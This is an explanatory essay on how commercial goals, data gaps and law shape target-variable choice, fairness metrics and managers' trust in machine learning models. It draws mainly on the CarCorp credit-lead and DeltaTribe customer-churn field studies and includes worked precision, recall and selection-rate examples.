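# How business priorities shape technical discussions about fairness and trust in machine learning

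## Fairness, trust and the commercial setting of machine learning

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting a mathematical model to past data instead of writing rules by hand. Companies build most of the machine learning systems now in use. They use them to screen job applicants, price loans, rank search results and predict which customers are about to leave. Researchers worry that such systems treat some groups of people worse than others, and that people rely on them without good reason. Much of the research treats fairness and trust as properties of a model that engineers can measure and improve. Other researchers study the firms where the engineers work, and ask how far revenue, deadlines and the fear of lawsuits determine what gets measured. Those firms usually call work on fairness and trust responsible AI, a label that also covers transparency, privacy, safety and accountability.

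### From a business goal to a prediction

Most of these systems use supervised learning. Engineers collect examples, each with some recorded facts, called features, and a known answer, called a label. For a sales job, the features might be an applicant's schooling and past employers, and the label might be how much that person sold in the first year. A training program repeatedly uses the model to predict the labels, measures the error, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. The engineers then try the finished model on examples they held back, known as test data. A new applicant has no label yet, so the company uses the model's score instead and picks a decision threshold, the score above which the system acts.

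The target variable is the quantity that the labels record. Somebody has to choose it, and the choice is seldom obvious. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants to hire "good" salespeople. The employer may mean personable ones, but no database has a column for that. Sales figures are easy to monitor, so a "good" employee becomes the person with the highest predicted sales. Sales are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one nobody recorded. Turning a broad goal into something a model can predict is called problem formulation. The training program runs on any column of numbers, so a poor choice of target produces no error message.

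Passi and Barocas describe several ways the choice of target can still do harm. The target may be unevenly distributed across groups. That alone need not be unlawful, but the employer might have had another target that served the business equally well and excluded fewer people. A model that does this is called a less discriminatory alternative, a term from American employment law. The labels may also be less accurate for one group than for another. The standard example is police data, where arrests are a racially biased proxy for crime. This fault is hard to detect because the test data usually carry labels from the same source as the training data, so a model that reproduces the bias will score well. Finally, the target may be harder to predict for some people from the available features, so the model makes more mistakes about them.

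A case from American universities, which Passi and Barocas also discuss, shows how financial goals can shape the choice of what to model. A university can spend $20,000 on a scholarship that covers one poor student's full tuition, or split the money into four $5,000 discounts for richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of those four students pays the remaining $15,000 a year, which leaves the university $240,000 better off over four years. To target the discounts well, the university needs a model of how each applicant responds to price. If it instead wanted the most diverse class that would reach a given graduation rate, it would need a different model and would give aid to different students.

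### Counting mistakes and comparing groups

Suppose a company's model screens 200 applicants for a sales job, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and selects some for interviews. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the company can later find out which of the 200 would have sold well.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would have sold well | 40 | 24 | 64 |
| Flagged, would not have | 10 | 6 | 16 |
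| Not flagged, would have sold well | 10 | 26 | 36 |
| Not flagged, would not have | 40 | 44 | 84 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly, here 64 of 80, or 0.80. Recall is the share of cases the model should have flagged that it flagged, here 64 of 100, or 0.64. Specificity is the share of cases it should have left alone that it left alone, here 84 of 100, or 0.84. Raising the decision threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall, because the model then flags fewer people, all with higher scores. Where to set the threshold depends on which mistake does more harm, and to whom. An employer that pays for every interview has a reason to prefer precision, but it also loses sales by never calling some good applicants, and those losses appear in no report.

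A fairness metric is a number that compares how a model treats different groups. Two of them recur throughout the literature. The ratio of selection rates ignores whether the predictions were right and compares only how often each group gets through:

ratio of selection rates = (flagged in B ÷ applicants in B) ÷ (flagged in A ÷ applicants in A) = (30 ÷ 100) ÷ (50 ÷ 100) = 0.6

The difference in recall looks only at people who deserved to get through:

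difference in recall = recall in A − recall in B = (40 ÷ 50) − (24 ÷ 50) = 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32

A good applicant from group B is much less likely to be picked than an equally good one from group A. But precision, the share of the model's picks that work out, is 0.80 in both groups, so a manager who looks only at precision will see no difference.

Recall is also harder to measure, because it requires knowing how rejected applicants would have done, and an employer rarely learns that. Selection rates need only a head count, which helps to explain their popularity. They are also popular because they are thought to have a basis in law. In 1978 the US agencies that enforced employment law issued guidelines under which a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths, or 0.8, would generally count as evidence of "adverse impact". Developers adopted this as a fairness test, but Raghavan and Kim show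 in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that doing so misreads the guidelines. The agencies meant the ratio as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to look at, and courts have generally declined to treat it as the test of discrimination. Even after a plaintiff shows a disparity, the employer may answer that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business, and the plaintiff may still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

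The ratio is also a crude statistic. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each select 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had ten of each. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the same test would have indicated bias against men.

The rule of thumb may not last, since the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines on disparate impact from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its hiring guidelines, and the National Law Review gave November 2026 as the projected date of final action. These steps do not repeal the statute under which plaintiffs sue, but they weaken one outside reason for a company to compute the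 ratio.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) finds that philosophers and psychologists agree on roughly this distinction. They also agree that trust depends on the task, so a person may sensibly rely on a system for one job but not another. People can trust a system too much or too little. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022), a review of earlier publications, cites evidence that people defer to machines when information conflicts, but also that they lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistake.

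Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give a stricter account of trust. In their view, a person trusts a system only if they see that relying on it could lead to something bad and accept that risk. The person trusts the system to keep a "contract", a stated or unstated promise about its behaviour, such as accuracy, privacy or equal treatment. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust is warranted when it results from this ability, and unwarranted when it results from something else, such as a sales presentation.

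Writers therefore need to say whose trust they mean. Jacovi and colleagues use credit scoring as an illustration. The loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults, while the applicant risks a refusal or a higher interest rate than she deserves. A model could do what the officer was promised without doing what the applicant believes she was promised. In a company, managers must also decide whether to use the model, and customers, often other businesses, must decide whether to keep paying for it. Regulators must judge whether the firm's account of the model is true. The people it scores may have no say and may not know it exists. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* found that publications dealt mostly with people who knowingly use a system for a task, and much less with those subject to its decisions.

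Researchers agree less on terminology than these definitions suggest. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 articles from two leading AI ethics conferences. They note that scholars use "trustworthiness" both for a real property of a system and for people's perception of that property. They also describe trustworthiness as a contested concept "shaped by those with the power to define it". In a firm, the people who approve the budget are likely to have that power.

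### Who sets the task

Data scientists do not usually choose their own problems. Executives set goals and budgets. Product managers turn the goals into features with dates attached, and business analysts supply knowledge of the market and often propose the measure of success. Data scientists and engineers find out what the data will support and build the model. Lawyers and compliance staff advise on which data the firm may hold and how much legal exposure a product creates. The division varies from firm to firm, and researchers know some of these people much better than others. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, meaning people who help to build or manage AI systems in companies. They found that the studies centre on engineers, user researchers and responsible AI specialists, and they call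 for more work on executives, product managers, lawyers and procurement staff. (Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft.)

Technical staff encounter commercial goals in different forms. Revenue may be the target variable itself, as in the hiring example. Customer retention may take the form of a request for better predictions, as when a seller of car-loan leads asked its data scientists to improve the leads so that dealers would keep buying. A launch date limits the time left for testing. Deng and colleagues report that people who evaluate fairness or privacy often work to timetables and budgets that product teams set, and that leaders push back when the work costs money or delays a release. Legal risk tends to take the form of a requirement or a prohibition.

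Some of these pressures support work on fairness. Deng and colleagues report that work on explaining models won support in some companies after customers asked for it, and that practitioners often cite regulation to get resources. Practitioners also make the "business case", arguing that responsible AI will earn or save the company money. Some researchers worry that a company persuaded by this argument will do only the work that is profitable.

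### The claims and their rivals

The studies bear on three claims about this setting. The most modest is that commercial goals influence what a model predicts, which errors count as expensive and when the model is good enough. The second is that these goals shape what trust means inside the firm, so that "trusting the model" becomes confidence that it will serve the business, regardless of its effect on the people it scores. The strongest is that commercial goals keep some concerns off the agenda, so that nobody writes a requirement, runs a test or assigns an engineer to address them. This third claim is by far the hardest to establish because the evidence for it is work that was not done.

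Each claim about business influence has alternative explanations. Teams may settle for a bad proxy because the data for a better one do not exist, and many companies face restrictions on collecting the demographic data that a fairness metric needs. Practitioners may also lack training. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which people who wanted to use fairness software did not understand how its metrics differed. Academic incentives could also be responsible. Mehrotra and colleagues found that articles at the two ethics conferences favoured technical precision over social questions, and engineers may have picked up that preference at university, before any employer could instil it. Law also influences what practitioners focus on, independently of profit. In the surveys that Deng and colleagues compared, practitioners consistently ranked privacy first among responsible AI concerns, which is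 consistent with the wide scope of privacy regulation.

In the review by Deng and colleagues, more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies put responsible AI behind other development work, and more than 120 also report gaps in knowledge or training, so counting papers will not decide between these explanations. The explanations also overlap. A firm can sometimes buy the missing data or pay for the missing training, so the shortage is partly a commercial decision when the firm declines to, but not when the law forbids collecting the data. To separate the explanations in a given case, it helps to ask what would have changed if the business goal had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

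Different kinds of evidence help answer different parts of that question. A researcher who spends months inside a company can watch employees turn a goal into a target variable and hear which alternatives they dropped, but sees only one or a few firms. Interviews, which dominate the literature, cover more workplaces and bring out pressures that no document records, though they depend on memory and on what employees feel free to tell a stranger. Surveys can show how common a view is among respondents. Experiments can show whether changing one condition changes a choice, usually in a simpler setting than a real product team. An analysis of publications shows what researchers with and without company ties study and leave out, but little about why. Internal records are the closest evidence of a decision because people wrote them at the time for colleagues, but outsiders generally see them only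 after a leak or a lawsuit, so they are a poor sample of ordinary business. Formal models can show what a profit-seeking firm would do under stated assumptions and how much profit it would lose to a fairness requirement, but not whether real firms reason that way.

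## Observation inside a company: turning a business goal into a prediction

Researchers seldom get to watch a company choose a target variable. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, and only three reported contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people as they work. Passi and Barocas could observe more closely because one of them worked for the company they studied. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) calls their study the most detailed account so far of how a team formulates a prediction problem in practice.

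Passi and Barocas studied a firm they call DataVector, a multi-billion-dollar American e-commerce and media company founded in the 1990s that owns smaller businesses in fields such as health and cars. From June to November 2017, one of them worked as a data scientist on its central team, which had eight to eleven members. The fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews with data scientists, product and project managers, business analysts and executives, as well as over 400 pages of notes and 100 photographs. The paper follows a single project, which that researcher did not lead. Passi and Barocas chose it because the work of formulating the problem stood out in it, and they report similar dynamics in several other projects.

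The notes on the modelling date from June 2017, during the work. The project manager and the business analyst explained the project's goals in interviews that November, after it had ended, so that part of the account depends on hindsight. All the interviewees were employees of the company, so the account includes what car dealers wanted and what borrowers needed only as employees described it.

### From loyal dealers to a credit score

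The project belonged to a DataVector subsidiary that Passi and Barocas call CarCorp. CarCorp sells information about "leads", people who want to buy a car on credit but have a low credit score (roughly 300 to 600 on a scale that runs to 850) or little credit history. Most leads submit their details online. CarCorp's customers are car dealers, not the people seeking loans. Dealers pay for names, addresses, and information about mortgages and jobs because few of them have the money or skill to collect leads themselves.

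CarCorp's technology project manager wanted "to improve the quality of our leads" so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff then had to decide what a good lead was. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. All agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this down to whether the person could get financing. But dealers apply different approval rules, so a person whom one dealer turns away may get a loan from another. The teams settled on defining a good lead for each dealer as a person that dealer would finance. This made the task a matching problem, in which a model would predict which dealer was most likely to approve each applicant.

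To train such a model, the data scientists needed records of past approvals. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it what happened afterwards, since they had little to gain by reporting back. The data scientists concluded that they had too few records to match leads to dealers, and they told the business team to invest in collecting more. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

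Credit scores were the obvious candidate because they weigh heavily in approvals. The business analyst said that two people could have the same age, income and housing payment in CarCorp's records and still have very different scores, and that a dealer who kept receiving applicants it could not finance would probably cancel. But the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US federal law, barred CarCorp from getting a person's exact score from a credit bureau without explicit consent, and applicants had no reason to give that consent to a company that did not lend. CarCorp had approximate ranges, such as 476–525, for about 10% of its leads. Some came from partner firms that asked applicants to report their own scores, and others with leads that CarCorp bought from lending agencies. Adding the range to the other data improved predictions of who would get financing. The business analysts had struggled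 to predict the ranges with ordinary statistics, so they wondered whether machine learning could do it for the other 90%.

The ranges did not line up, because one supplier used 476–525 and another 451–500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the analysts found a shortcut. Market research, and to some extent word of mouth, suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval. If only the 500 threshold mattered, the data scientist could put 376–425 and 401–450 in the same bin and ignore the overlap. The target variable became whether a person had a credit score above 500.

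Passi and Barocas describe the result as a chain of proxies.

| What CarCorp wanted | What took its place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers who keep buying | Better leads | Dealers pay for leads |
| Better leads | People who can get financing | Staff agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business |
| People who can get financing | Each dealer's decisions | Approval rules differ from dealer to dealer |
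| Each dealer's decisions | A credit score above 500 | Few dealers shared decisions, and CarCorp had some score ranges |

The shortcut did not remove the hardest cases. A large number of records fell in the 476–525 range, which straddles the line, and the data scientist's models could sort those people only slightly better than a coin toss. The team looked for outside data, starting with free tax-agency figures on income, tax returns and housing affordability for each zip code. None of these helped. Experian, a credit bureau, sold richer data, but the data scientist could not tell whether it would help without buying it, and Experian's online description did not convince him. The company decided against the purchase and halted the project two months later for lack of progress.

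Staff disagreed about why the project had failed. The data scientist blamed the data. The business analyst thought the business side had expected "magic", and that the task was close to hopeless because everyone in the records already had trouble getting a loan. He said people have bad credit for thousands of reasons, including gambling, divorce and unstable income, and CarCorp had no way to record most of them. He had started by asking what makes a good lead, but by November he was judging the project by its last proxy, which was whether it could tell low credit scores apart. CRISP-DM, the most widely adopted guide to running data projects, places the translation of business goals into a technical problem in its first phase, but at CarCorp this translation continued throughout the project.

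### Four applicants and two rules

CarCorp never used either formulation, so nobody lost a loan because of them. To see what the choice would have meant for applicants, suppose that CarCorp knew four people's exact credit scores and had a working matching model, which gave each person's chance of approval at the dealer most likely to approve them. CarCorp would forward anyone whose best chance is at least 0.3 under the matching rule, and anyone with a score above 500 under the cut-off rule.

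| Applicant | Credit score | Best predicted chance of approval | Forwarded under matching | Forwarded under the 500 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| B | 520 | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| C | 560 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 450 | 0.05 | No | No |

Each rule forwards two people, but matching includes A and the cut-off includes B instead. The argument for matching is that a dealer would probably lend to A, and the cut-off keeps the two from ever meeting. Passi and Barocas point out that the cut-off would also change the market over time, because dealers who used to lend to people with scores below 500 would stop receiving them.

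The argument for the cut-off rests on B, and its strength depends on why the model predicted 0.10. A matching model learns from dealers' past decisions. Dealers may have refused people like B because those people could not repay, in which case forwarding B wastes everyone's time. Or they may have refused them out of prejudice, for example because of their neighbourhood. Then the model has learned the prejudice, and the cut-off gives B a chance that matching would deny. The prediction is 0.10 in both cases, and CarCorp could not tell from the model's test results which explanation was correct.

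Passi and Barocas don't favor either option. They argue that someone who mainly wants to widen people's chances of borrowing has reason to prefer matching, while someone who wants to counteract dealers' existing biases may prefer the cut-off. This seems right, but credit scores can also be biased, so the cut-off is not a neutral standard for judging the dealers.

A fairness metric would not settle the choice between the rules either. If A and C belong to one group and B and D to another, matching forwards everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, while the cut-off forwards half of each, giving equal selection rates. If A and D are in one group and B and C in the other, matching gives equal rates and the cut-off forwards only one group. The metric can help a team choose between the rules only if someone computes it for both, and a team that has already settled on the 500 line has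 no second rule to test.

Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, complain that in practice work on bias often consists only of enforcing an arbitrarily chosen fairness metric, for instance by constraining training or adjusting the finished model's outputs. Both steps come after someone has chosen the prediction target. At CarCorp, an engineer could have equalised the share of each group that the model marked as "above 500" without learning that A had a willing dealer.

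### What decided the formulation

Passi and Barocas report that the staff "did not explicitly debate the ethical implications of their own systems". Business requirements, the available data, the cost of more data and the kind of task an algorithm could handle influenced the formulation much more than anyone's moral commitments did. Passi and Barocas do not accuse anyone of callousness, and they say that every translation of a goal into data is imperfect. Each step at CarCorp had a sensible reason, but none of the reported reasons concerned what would happen to the applicant.

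This finding deserves some weight, because a colleague who sat with the team for months would probably have heard any open argument about fairness. But employees may have had doubts they kept to themselves, or they may have thought it too early to worry, since the model did not work yet and a review before launch might have raised the issue. Passi and Barocas quote a warning from an earlier white paper, co-written by Barocas, that teams make many of these decisions quickly, before anyone knows whether the system will succeed, and seldom go back to them. CarCorp's project ended too soon to show whether that would have happened there.

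The case is good evidence that commercial goals influence what a model predicts, but much weaker evidence that they keep concerns off the agenda. Showing that would require some sign of what held the concern back. Nobody in the published account proposed a fairer target and had it rejected because of the cost, and the staff may never have thought of the concern.

### Money or missing data

The first steps from CarCorp's business goal to a prediction depended on who paid the company, not only on what data it lacked. Suppose borrowers, rather than dealers, had paid CarCorp, and nothing else had been different. A good match would then have meant something like the dealer with the lowest interest rate, or a loan the borrower could keep up with. Passi and Barocas mention that people with poor credit have difficulty negotiating interest rates, yet none of the targets CarCorp considered included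 the rate. The data on rates might have been missing too, but the team would have looked for them and noticed the gap. CarCorp's source of income therefore decided whose satisfaction the model was supposed to predict, and nobody had to argue for it.

The last link is different because a shortage of data worked against the commercial goal. CarCorp's team gave up matching because it lacked the approval records, not because the cut-off was more profitable. In the invented example, if the predictions are right, the two people forwarded under matching would produce 0.60 + 0.80 = 1.4 loans on average, against 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.9 under the cut-off. Dealers would have preferred matching, and so would A.

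That shortage itself had commercial causes, though. Dealers kept their decisions to themselves because CarCorp gave them no good reason to share. It could perhaps have offered cheaper leads to dealers who reported back, but Passi and Barocas do not say what that would have cost. Credit scores were missing mainly for legal reasons. The data scientist doubted that Experian's data would help, so the decision about buying it may not have been only about saving money. A university laboratory might have hesitated over the same purchase.

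Interviews by Guerdan and colleagues allow a comparison with data scientists who have no clients. In late 2023, they interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare, some at universities and some in companies. They asked each person to describe how they had arrived at the target variable in a past project, and then to work through a hypothetical case. The interviewees usually started with the data they had and reworked the problem until it was good enough, rather than starting with a concept and collecting data to measure it. They often replaced a target that did not work with another one, and Guerdan and colleagues classify CarCorp's change of target as an example of this.

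A university research associate who wanted to predict "health complications" of diabetes also changed the target to suit the data. The first target, heart disease, proved hard to predict from the available biological markers, so the researcher switched to kidney function. This was controversial because the kidney markers used as inputs were closely related to the definition of the outcome, so good results might mean very little. The researcher accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a new prediction method, and would have been stricter with a tool meant for patients. No customer was involved, but academic incentives, here the wish to show that a method works, seem to have had much the same effect as a client.

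Companies do sometimes abandon a flawed project. An analyst working in industry told Guerdan and colleagues about a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease. It predicted test results accurately, but the analyst realised that the patients with test results were people who had already looked ill to a doctor, while the clinic meant to use the model on everyone who came in. The team found no way around the flaw because, as the analyst put it, "you can't create data that don't exist." They dropped the project, although it had strong backing and was nearing completion.

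Guerdan and colleagues also found that many of their interviewees were flexible about validity, which is whether a target measures what it is supposed to measure, but rigid about predictive performance. One interviewee would not go ahead with a project unless the model scored at least 0.7 on a common measure of how well it ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The CarCorp team followed the same pattern. It accepted a partly word-of-mouth rule about the number 500 in place of dealers' actual decisions, and stopped only when the model's accuracy came out near chance. This matters for fairness because a target that misrepresents one group is a failure of validity. A team that checks accuracy strictly and validity loosely is likely to miss that failure, whether or not it has a profit motive.

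Other interviews do show a company's interests affecting what it measures. An analyst with ties to both industry and academia had built a measure of student "engagement" that combined several outcomes, and showed it to software engineers and product managers. They distrusted it when it contradicted what they already believed about their new features. The analyst thought the combined measure was in some ways more valid, but went back to a single outcome that colleagues regarded as "hard data". People with a stake in the features had a say in how to measure the features' success, and more data would not have solved that problem.

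Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024), in *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, interviewed ten senior computer scientists at European institutions who do research on fairness. One, a professor in Italy, had worked with a bank on a fair credit-scoring model. His group could have built separate models to predict default within six months, within a year and so on, so that users could choose the period they cared about. Building and maintaining several models was too expensive for the bank, so the idea went no further. The choice of period affects borrowers because changing it can reverse the ranking of two applicants. The professor said the obstacle was cost, not missing data, which makes this the clearest example here of money deciding a prediction target. However, this is one person's recollection, without the bank's account.

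The same researchers described similar constraints in their own laboratories. Their projects usually lasted three to five years, and they gave priority to problems they could finish in that time and fitted the work to the skills of their existing staff. One said that projects typically end before any real user tries the software. So a shortage of money or time is not in itself evidence of commercial influence.

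These interviews are a limited test of CarCorp's case. Guerdan and colleagues recruited people from their own professional networks, in fields where many practitioners care about pupils or patients, and none of the 15 worked in consumer lending. Still, the academic cases make it hard to blame business for every change to the target. At CarCorp, the commercial goal determined who counted as the customer and what success meant. Missing data and credit-reporting law explain most of the steps from there to the 500 line. The company's unwillingness to pay for better data also explains some of them, but nobody can say how much without knowing whether the better data would have worked.

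### Whether teams now raise fairness earlier

The CarCorp fieldwork took place in 2017, and habits may have changed since. Within a few years, at least one large company was describing the problem in much the same terms as its critics. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), a team at Facebook, described how they applied fairness methods to the company's systems. They separated questions of value, such as how a system should balance the interests of different people, from the factual question of whether the system achieves that balance. CarCorp's staff never asked the first kind of question. However, the paper is a company's description of its own work, and it doesn't show that product teams follow the procedure.

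Deng and colleagues contrast the 2019 study with recent research and conclude that many AI teams now look for bias in training data, and try to anticipate harm to marginalised groups, while they are still formulating the problem. If so, the silence at CarCorp was partly due to when the study was done. The five studies they cite vary a good deal in how well they support this conclusion.

The 2023 paper by Inie, Stray and Derczynski fits this topic least. It is about red teaming, in which people attack a language model to make it misbehave. Red teaming happens after the model is built, so we learn little from it about how teams choose what to predict.

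*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 people who work in software and deliberately looked beyond AI. Only 14% of them were data scientists. Of the 180 people who answered a question about whether their employer considers how new features might affect demographic groups differently, 67 (37%) chose "rarely" or "never". This suggests that many software teams think about such effects at least some of the time. But the question asked about new features rather than target variables, and a single survey cannot show a change since 2017.

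Bar-Gil, Ron and Czerniak (2024) studied the use of AI in personnel departments. According to *AI Ethics in People Analytics*, a post on the trade blog myHRfuture, their research combined a literature review with two case studies and favoured strategies that fit the technology to the company's culture from design to deployment. The research covers the relevant stage, but in only two cases. The remaining two studies, both from 2024, also seem closer to the subject. Browne, Drage and McInerney wrote about tech workers' views of ethical issues in AI development, and Wang, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou wrote about putting algorithmic fairness into practice.

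Even if those last two fully support the claim, the evidence fits "some teams" better than "many". The comparison also starts from limited evidence, largely from one company in one year. Barocas co-wrote both the fieldwork paper and the review. Looking for bias in the training data is only part of what was missing at CarCorp. A team could carefully check its credit-score ranges for errors about particular groups without ever asking whether a credit score was the right thing to predict.

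The law may be the main reason some companies have become more attentive to fairness. The Italian professor told Fahimi and colleagues that his partner company's interest in fairness techniques was "motivated by the rules, by the law", and compared it to privacy, which he said nobody cared about until regulation arrived. A Dutch professor described an insurer that wanted to be ready for legislation, and to influence the discussion if it could, though it did not necessarily think its models were unfair. Such a firm treats fairness as one more business requirement when it formulates the problem, and its interest could fade if the legislation never came.

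Outsiders can check little of what happens at this stage. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners say that fairness software mostly tests a model's predictions and gives little help with earlier work. Several of the papers call on companies to document early decisions, including how they formulated the problem, because current records tend to cover only the evaluation and the outputs. At CarCorp, a record limited to those would have shown that the model could not predict whether a person's credit score was above or below 500, but it would have left out the dealers who might have lent to people below that score.

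## Observation inside a company: how managers come to trust a model

*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes two projects. In one, CarCorp's data scientist eventually got a respectable-looking performance score from his credit-score model but could not persuade the business team to use it. In the other, the business team took only minutes to accept a model with a much lower score. Passi and Jackson organise both accounts around four disputes, which they call tensions: whether numbers need interpretation, whether results should match intuition, whether the data is credible, and whether a model must be explained.

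The paper draws on the same fieldwork as the study of how CarCorp formulated its problem. Passi and Jackson call the parent company DeepNetwork and the loan-lead business AutoServe, while Passi and Barocas call them DataVector and CarCorp. Both papers report the same six months and the same number of interviews, and some remarks appear in both with the same date but a different speaker's name. Because both rely on one researcher's notes, their agreement about how the company worked does not confirm either account.

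Because the researcher worked on the data science team, business staff were reluctant to criticise the team in interviews and offered remarks such as "your team did its best". The researcher had to remind them that the interviews were for research and promise not to pass on complaints. The staff may have distrusted the models more than the quotations suggest.

### A model that was right 30% of the time

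The second project belonged to DeltaTribe, another subsidiary, which sells online customer-management services to thousands of businesses such as dental and veterinary practices. The company wanted to predict which customers were about to cancel. Two data scientists had each built a model. One model used two years of monthly subscription records, such as which services a customer had enabled. The other used a log of customers' activity on the platform. The company overwrote this log every day, so the second model had far less history, but its "accuracy" was still higher, at about 30% compared with 20%. The director of data science was disappointed in both models. A business analyst who had hoped for 80% or 90% said his expectations "were shattered".

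Accuracy usually means the share of all predictions that are correct, but the paper's footnotes define it for both projects as what is normally called precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. DeltaTribe's technology chief spoke of 500 potential leavers a month. If the company had 10,000 customers, a model that never flagged anyone would be useless, yet it would be right about 9,500 of them and so have an accuracy of 95% in the usual sense. With a precision of 30%, three in ten flagged customers would really leave, six times the share that staff would find by phoning customers at random. The 80% or 90% that the analyst hoped for was therefore modest as ordinary accuracy but far too much to expect as precision.

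The data scientists also defended the score by saying that customers cancel for reasons no database records, such as an order from the boss, so nobody could predict cancellations well. They added that some correct predictions were better than none. In Passi and Jackson's summary, they saw the score as 30 more than zero instead of 70 less than 100. But zero is the wrong baseline, because calling customers at random would also reach some who were about to leave. If a fifth of DeltaTribe's customers had been leaving anyway, the weaker model would have done no better than random calls. The paper does not give the share who left, so readers cannot tell how good either model was.

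The team also changed how it presented the results to the business side. It had first labeled each customer as likely to cancel or not. It then replaced the labels with probabilities and listed the customers from highest to lowest risk. The director was frank about the purpose: "By doing this we deemphasize the 30%".

A ranked list can be a real improvement. A company with enough staff for 100 calls needs the 100 customers most likely to leave, and a model that is right about 30% of everyone it flags might be right about 60% of those at the top. Checking this requires counting how many of the top 100 later leave, and Passi and Jackson report no such check. The list also makes mistakes harder to notice. If a dental practice stays, a model that labeled it as leaving was wrong, but that one case can't show that a probability of 0.6 was wrong.

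Across several projects, staff tended to break disappointing scores into their parts and put them in context, but they often took good scores at face value and passed them along. This habit is risky because a good score can be just as misleading.

### Results that look familiar

In June 2017 the data scientists presented the cancellation results to DeltaTribe's two business analysts. The meeting lasted an hour, and both analysts called the results "useful" within minutes. Nobody looked at individual customer accounts, and performance metrics came up once. A feature importance list, which ranks the recorded facts about customers by how much weight a model gives them, persuaded the analysts. Facts near the top included whether a customer had enabled email and voice services and how much it used the platform. The director asked the analysts whether this matched their gut feeling. "Definitely!"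 one said. "These are things we already focus on."

Such a list can expose a model that relies on something absurd, such as the customer's account number. But a model can give weight to sensible features and still predict badly. The analysts already watched the things on the list, so it gave them little reason to think the model would find departing customers they would have missed.

One of the analysts asked why a feature that DeltaTribe considered important was missing from the top ten. The data science team's project manager replied that the company might already be acting on it so well that it no longer distinguished customers who cancelled from those who stayed. That could be true. If staff phone every customer who stops logging in and win most of them back, not logging in will no longer predict cancellation. But he gave no evidence, and once staff accept this sort of answer, no list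 of top features can count against a model, because they can take familiar features as confirmation and missing ones as a sign that the business has done its job. The team could have tested the idea by training a model on the oldest subscription records, if those included the feature, and checking whether it mattered more then.

In another project at the company, business staff rejected a model whose results entirely matched what they knew, saying they learned nothing new from it. They seem to have wanted results that mostly, but not entirely, matched what they knew.

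*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) found the same tendency among doctors, so it should not be put down to commerce. In the study, 22 doctors and 22 computer science students said whether they would recommend a series of imaginary image-recognition models, all supposedly 97% accurate. Each explanation of a model highlighted part of an image and had a score for how faithfully it represented the model's behaviour. With chest X-rays, the doctors' trust depended on whether the highlighted region made medical sense, largely regardless of the faithfulness score. Students whom the researchers had taught to tell male from female butterflies behaved the same way with butterflies. People without the relevant knowledge tended to go by the faithfulness score, although not all of those results were statistically significant.

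The groups were small and the models were hypothetical, but DeltaTribe's analysts probably behaved as experts generally do when a machine appears to agree with them. Their expertise came from the business. They knew what kept customers paying, so they judged models against that knowledge.

### Which mistakes the company minds

DeltaTribe's technology chief cared most about not missing any customer who might leave. He told the researcher that if the 2,700 or so customers his staff contacted each month were certain to include all 500 potential leavers, "that's gold for me". A list of 1,000 that still contained all 500 would be better, but he was content to leave that for later. The table shows his two cases, again assuming 10,000 customers, and an invented third in which a cautious model flags only 150.

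| | Contact 2,700 | Contact 1,000 | Contact 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers contacted | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Other customers contacted | 2,200 | 500 | 50 |
| Recall | 500 ÷ 500 = 100% | 500 ÷ 500 = 100% | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% |
| Precision | 500 ÷ 2,700 = 18.5% | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% | 100 ÷ 150 = 66.7% |
| Specificity | 7,300 ÷ 9,500 = 76.8% | 9,000 ÷ 9,500 = 94.7% | 9,450 ÷ 9,500 = 99.5% |

Recall matters to a company trying to keep its revenue, because every departing customer it fails to identify is a lost subscription. Precision matters to whoever manages the staff who call customers. Specificity matters to a company that wants to avoid bothering contented customers or giving them unneeded discounts.

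The technology chief would have been very happy with the first column, even though its precision is lower than the 20% of DeltaTribe's weaker model. His analyst considered precision of 20% to 30% a failure. Passi and Jackson do not report the real models' recall, so we can't tell whether the chief would have liked them.

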